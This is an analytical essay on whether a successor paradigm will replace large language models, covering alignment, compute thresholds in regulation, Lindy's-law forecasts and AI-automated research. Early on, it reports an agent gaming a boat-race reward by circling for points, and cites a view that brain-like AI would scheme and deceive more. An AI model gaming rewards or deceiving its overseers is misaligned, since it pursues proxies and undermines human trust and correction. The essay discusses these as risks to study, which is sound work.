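Much of today's work on alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend, relies on pretraining with human text. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work at DeepMind, told the publication Transformer that predicting people's writing gives a model an approximation of human values. He said these values average out to something fairly normal, and developers can then adjust the model to be honest, helpful and harmless. He thinks we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising such models first, and that AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous".

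A system that learns only from rewards has no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, an agent learned to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The same behaviour would be far more serious in a system that ran a hospital or power grid.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback penalises a system for drifting too far from its starting model, which already writes roughly as people do because it was pretrained on human data. If a new approach replaced that pretraining, developers could still use human ratings, but the penalty would keep the system close to a model that behaved nothing like a person. Developers would also lose the chance to read the system's reasoning if it did not reason in words.

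How many current methods carry over depends on which approach comes next. Neurosymbolic systems would keep the language model and most of these methods, while Silver's approach deliberately removes human data. A JEPA world model only predicts what will happen, so the safety of a system built on one would depend heavily on the goals developers gave to the part that acts.

Byrnes expects the most severe break from language models. He thinks brain-like AI would be much more prone to scheming and deception than they are. It would also keep learning after testing, so it could later learn to do things it had failed to do in the test. He sees little hope of using such systems to help with alignment, because by the time they were good enough to help, they could easily invent superintelligence. He estimates that superintelligence would arrive at most two years after the first clearly relevant system.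 Researchers would therefore have to solve the main safety problems while the new approach still looked unimportant.

Marblestone and Byrnes agree that human text makes language models easier to align, but that doesn't mean extending these models is safe. As developers train them more heavily on automatically checked results, human text shapes a smaller share of what they learn, and some of the difficulties of reward-driven systems may return.

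### Rules based on large data centres

Many proposals for governing AI assume that dangerous systems need enormous amounts of compute, which governments can find and measure. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Byrnes thinks a brain-like system could learn from scratch on roughly one consumer graphics card, with a thousand times less compute than developers used for language models in 2022. The largest of those models took very roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations, so his guess is between 10²¹ and 10²², at least a thousand times below the EU's threshold. By his estimate, tens of thousands of people and organisations worldwide could then train superintelligence, so knowing where all the big data centres are would help only slightly.

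He also worries that some safety measures could backfire. In his 2023 essay, he argued that scaling and the search for better algorithms compete for effort, so a pause on giant training runs might speed up the search. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he adds that campaigns against language models can help the researchers trying to replace them, because those researchers can present their own work as safer.

His compute estimate is the least certain part of his argument. He offers it as a guess, based on his views about what calculations the brain performs. Critics replied that the first version of a new method is usually inefficient. They expect that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a large cluster to train a cruder system that can automate much of AI research. In that case, rules based on compute would apply to the first dangerous systems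 but become less effective later, as the method needed less compute. However, AlexNet was trained on two consumer graphics cards, so a new approach can overtake a field without a data centre.

Data centres could matter even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) argues that the computers bought for language models make it easier to experiment with other methods and to scale up any that succeed. That makes a sudden change more dangerous, but it gives governments a reason to keep monitoring those computers.

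Such rules would probably also apply to the other proposed replacements. World models need huge amounts of video, and learning by trial and error usually takes a great deal of practice. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, whereas a person can learn to drive in about 50 hours. Unless LeCun or Silver finds a much more efficient way for their systems to learn, those systems will need large data centres too.

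## How far past changes can predict the next one

No rival has overtaken the large language model so far, so a forecast of when that will happen has to rely on the record of earlier changes. Scott Alexander has made numerical estimates from that record with a short formula, whose result depends heavily on what we count as a change.

### Alexander's estimate

In the May 2026 post that contains his family tree of methods, Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked how long we should expect to wait for an advance as revolutionary as the transformer, or as deep learning. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In the version he needs, something that has lasted a years will last at least t more with probability

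a / (a + t)

If t equals a, the probability is one half, so the median remaining time equals the present age. For a 25% chance that it has ended, the probability of survival must be three quarters:

a / (a + t) = 3/4, so t = a/3

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010. That makes it 16 years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of a successor to it within about five years.

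He argues that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should therefore allow a 25% chance that the paradigm arrives in three to five years. He thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers is growing so fast. He also expects little delay between invention and use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computers needed to run a new approach at scale now exist.

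The arithmetic is right, but the rule estimates when some equally important advance will arrive, and that advance may not be the one AGI needs. LeCun, Silver, Marcus and Byrnes disagree about what language models lack, so a breakthrough that satisfied one of them could fail to answer the others' objections. If AGI needs a new paradigm, 25% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. The rule also doesn't predict whether developers would add the new advance to language models or use it to replace them.

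### Where the formula comes from

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends Lindy's law as a default for people who know nothing about the process. Suppose you pass a geyser with a sign saying it last erupted 100,000 years ago. You would be surprised to see it erupt in the next hour, because that would mean you had arrived at the very end of an enormous cycle. You wouldn't be surprised if it had last erupted ten minutes ago.

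The physicist Carlton Caves (2008) criticised this reasoning in *Predicting future duration from present age*, where he called the formula Gott's rule. If you come across something at a random moment in its life and don't know its age, you have an even chance of being in the first half. Once you know the age, the forecast depends on how long things of that kind usually last.

Caves gives a baseball example. The Chicago White Sox had last won the World Series in 1917, so in 1996 the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning another by 2005. Assuming they had the same chance as every other team each year gave 26%. They won in 2005. Caves concludes that the rule is suitable only when we know of no natural time scale for the thing in question.

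Toby Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) offers a better justification. Suppose a method has the same unknown chance of ending every year. The longer it survives, the more evidence we have that this chance is low, even if the method itself becomes no more robust. If we start by treating every value up to some maximum as equally likely, the result approaches Alexander's formula.

This describes our ignorance about paradigms fairly well, but Ord also shows that the Lindy effect disappears if something's yearly chance of ending grows exponentially, as it does for people in old age. That could happen in AI if discoveries kept pace with a rapidly growing number of researchers. Alexander thinks that new ideas also get harder to find, and that in most fields this roughly cancels out the growth in researchers, leaving about the same time between advances. But if we knew that interval, we should use it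 to predict the next change instead of the transformer's age.

There is also more than one Lindy's law. Ord points out that either the median remaining life or the average remaining life can always equal the present age, but not both. Alexander's formula uses the median. The version based on the average squares the survival probability:

(a / (a + t))²

This brings the 25% point forward to 1.4 years for the transformer and 2.5 years for deep learning. We can't tell from the history of machine learning which version to prefer.

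### Dates, and a list made in hindsight

The exact starting dates have a modest effect. Moving a date by one year changes the 25% point by four months. For example, dating deep learning from AlexNet in 2012 instead of from 2010 lowers the 25% point from 5.3 years to 4.7.

The choice of landmarks matters much more. Alexander's family tree has six, from neural networks in the 1950s to step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Someone could have used the rule three years after each of the first four to calculate a median date for the next one.

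| Landmark | Median forecast for the next | Next landmark on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks (taken as 1958) | 1964 | 1967 |
| Several layers (1967) | 1973 | 2010 |
| Deep learning (2010) | 2016 | 2017 |
| Transformer (2017) | 2023 | 2022 |

Three of the forecasts are good and one is off by 37 years. But Alexander's list has a long gap only because he was tracing the approaches that led to chatbots. It leaves out the 1986 work on backpropagation, along with expert systems and support vector machines, which many people at the time thought were the future of the field. A forecaster in 1995 would have made a different list and got different dates.

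Hindsight also affects the end of the list. In 2017 the transformer was a better way to translate, and its wider importance became clear only later. The next landmark may already have been published without being recognized, in which case the interval between it and its successor has already begun.

One way to use more of the history is a formula from Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. If S events have occurred, the first of them T years ago, the chance of no further event in the next t years is

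(1 + t/T)^(−S)

With a single event this is the same as Alexander's formula. With more events from the list, it gives these waits from 2026:

| Landmarks counted | S | T | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1 | 9 years | 3.0 years | 9.0 years |
| Deep learning and transformer | 2 | 16 years | 2.5 years | 6.6 years |
| The same, plus several layers | 3 | 59 years | 5.9 years | 15.3 years |
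| Deep learning, transformer, RLHF and reasoning | 4 | 16 years | 1.2 years | 3.0 years |
| All six | 6 | 68 years | 3.3 years | 8.3 years |

Alexander's three years falls well within this range, but the median varies fivefold. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula performs poorly when there are few events and we have other reasons to expect a long wait.

### The answer depends on the level

The rows of that table differ partly because they count changes of different sizes. This is clearer if we apply Alexander's formula to one layer of today's systems at a time.

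| What would have to give way | In place since | 25% chance within | Chance of lasting five more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR as the newest main training stage | 2024 | 8 months | 29% |
| RLHF | 2022 | 1.3 years | 44% |
| The transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 64% |
| Neural networks as the leading approach | 2012 | 4.7 years | 74% |
| Backpropagation | 1986 | 13 years | 89% |

Predictions of the next paradigm shift depend on what counts as a paradigm. Training recipes change every few years, but neural networks have not been replaced since 2012. Two people could therefore apply the same formula to the same history and disagree about whether the next paradigm is imminent or distant.

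A forecast of "a new paradigm by 2030" therefore means little unless it specifies the layer. The table also marks every change as the end of the older approach, though RLVR was usually added to RLHF rather than replacing it. For the upper rows, the formula is better at predicting when a new approach will arrive than when an old one will disappear.

### How often technology jumps

Even with a good estimate of the date, we would not know how abrupt the change will be. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, is the broadest attempt to measure how often technologies advance suddenly. The group looked for inventions that seemed to have produced sudden progress, chose a measure for each, and expressed the jumps in years of progress, as it did for AlexNet.

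The group examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

| Size of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 100 years, and clearly off the earlier trend | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row. On average, a trend had about 0.001 such jumps a year, or roughly a 1% chance per decade. Thousands of years of sparse early records lower that rate, but jumps of this kind were also rare among new data points, at 1.4%. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they regard their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Their two AI trends were ImageNet and the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. Neither had a jump of even ten years, as AlexNet's gain on ImageNet was smaller than that.

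A jump in performance is a different event from a change of method, so this is not the base rate for replacement. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it was still a ship. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features, yet the jump in performance equaled only a few years of progress at the earlier rate. The survey gives us reason to doubt that the next approach will bring a century of progress at once, but it doesn't show whether a new approach will come at all.

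The individual cases are more instructive than the counts. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains why the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record speed for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Intercontinental missiles later overtook aeroplanes in the same way, and Grace thinks an observer who compared the two rates of improvement could have predicted this.

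A rival to language models could follow this pattern and be useless for most tasks until it passed some threshold. Byrnes expects something similar. If that is how it develops, its rate of improvement would be a better warning than its current performance.

### Whether success narrows the search

The intervals between past breakthroughs are a poor guide to when the next will come if the field now searches for ideas differently. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that it does in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They argue that each breakthrough attracts researchers and reduces the variety of ideas from which a successor could come. Two of them also worked on the study of researchers' careers after 2012.

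Researchers analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each year, they took the ten most distinctive keywords from every abstract and measured how unevenly attention was spread across keywords, using the Gini coefficient (0 if every keyword gets equal attention, close to 1 if a few get nearly all of it). The coefficient stayed flat until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

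Researchers also moved into AI, which was the destination of 53.8% of the 918,862 recorded moves between AI, systems and theory. Even if all the other moves were out of AI, arrivals would exceed departures by about 70,000. The probability of moving peaks at an age of 31.8, which Lu and colleagues count in years since a person's first publication. That would put the peak late in a career, although they take it to mean that the typical migrant is mid-career.

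Lu and colleagues tracked ideas by treating each noun as one. They count a noun as established when at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years, and as dead when it has not been established for three years. The number of new nouns surged after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then declined each time. The researchers also fitted an S-shaped curve to the number of living nouns in each period. The number later fell below the curve, more steeply after the transformer than after AlexNet. They report a similar cycle in structural biology.

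The rise in concentration is the stronger finding, since it holds for different numbers of keywords. But it happened only once. The Gini coefficient did not change after 2012, so it does not support the claim that every breakthrough narrows attention. The evidence for exhaustion is even weaker. The fitted curve has six adjustable parameters, and there are only about six yearly values from 2012 to 2017, so a close fit is little evidence that the curve is right. Lu and colleagues concede that too few years have passed since 2022 to draw a firm conclusion about language models.

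Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) adds that researchers can express a new idea in old words and that much industrial research never appears in papers. The transformer also spread while investment and computing power were growing, so the study can't show that the transformer caused the narrowing.

Even if the narrowing is real, it need not delay a successor much, because a larger field can give a smaller share of its attention to alternatives and still have more people working on them. Neural network research continued through years of little support with only a handful of committed researchers. The narrowing may do more to slow the adoption of a new approach, since reviewers and students would know less about it.

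### Money tied to one design

Commercial incentives also favour the present approach. Alexander argues that the leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while language models still turn more compute into better results. If that stops, he expects progress to resume after a few months of confusion, during which the laboratories try proposals they already have. A few months seems optimistic, because deep networks needed years of work on training methods before they beat support vector machines, and a proposal untested at scale may have undiscovered problems.

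Investment in the current design makes it easier to exchange one component than to replace the whole system. LeCun's world models could run on most of the chips built for language models, but an approach that needed quite different operations would meet the difficulty Hooker describes with capsule networks.

### AI that does AI research

The largest difference from earlier periods is that AI systems built with the current approach can now help look for its successor. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

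Leading a task differs from choosing a good direction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a more relevant test, in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is a quick improvement, but choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project.

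The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a forecast with a much shorter timeline in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it.

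The forecast deserves attention, but it has changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Before the November revision, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance of such a researcher before 2029. One new estimate with a wide range accounted for much of the change.

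If research goes twice as fast and paradigms arrive in proportion to research, Alexander's three years for the transformer become 18 months. But automated research may not speed up every kind of discovery equally. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared ideas generated by AI agents with later human papers that cited the same starting literature. The AI ideas were closer to that literature in all twelve scientific fields tested, with an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for the human papers. A more distant idea isn't necessarily more important, and better models may explore more widely. Still, the result suggests that AI researchers would at first speed up improvements to the current approach more than the search for a different one.

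If Lifland and colleagues are right, language models will be able to do most AI research before Alexander's 25% point for the transformer, which falls in 2029. AI systems might then invent the transformer's successor, and we could infer very little about how long that would take from the intervals between discoveries by people.

### What to watch for

Since the historical record can't settle the question, new observations should count for more. These would help to separate extension from replacement:

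| What to watch | Evidence for extension | Evidence for replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Returns on compute | Language models keep improving as developers spend more | Their gains level off while a rival's continue |
| A rival at several sizes | Its advantage shrinks as it grows | It starts behind but gains more from each increase in compute |
| Learning on the job | Developers add a procedure that updates a language model's weights | A system masters new subjects without ever having trained on large amounts of text |
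| The starting point of the best systems | A pretrained language model | A network trained mainly on video, action or its own experience |
| Specialists' skills | Work on pretraining and RLHF stays in demand | Laboratories stop needing most of it |

Comparing a rival approach with the current one at several sizes would probably give the earliest warning of a shift, since LSTMs and transformers differed less in small experiments than in large ones. It is also expensive, because it requires training the rival many times before it is useful. New records by language models in mathematics or programming would be weaker evidence about whether a shift is coming. They would show that the present approach still has room to improve, but AlexNet's predecessors were also improving in 2011, the year before it overtook them.
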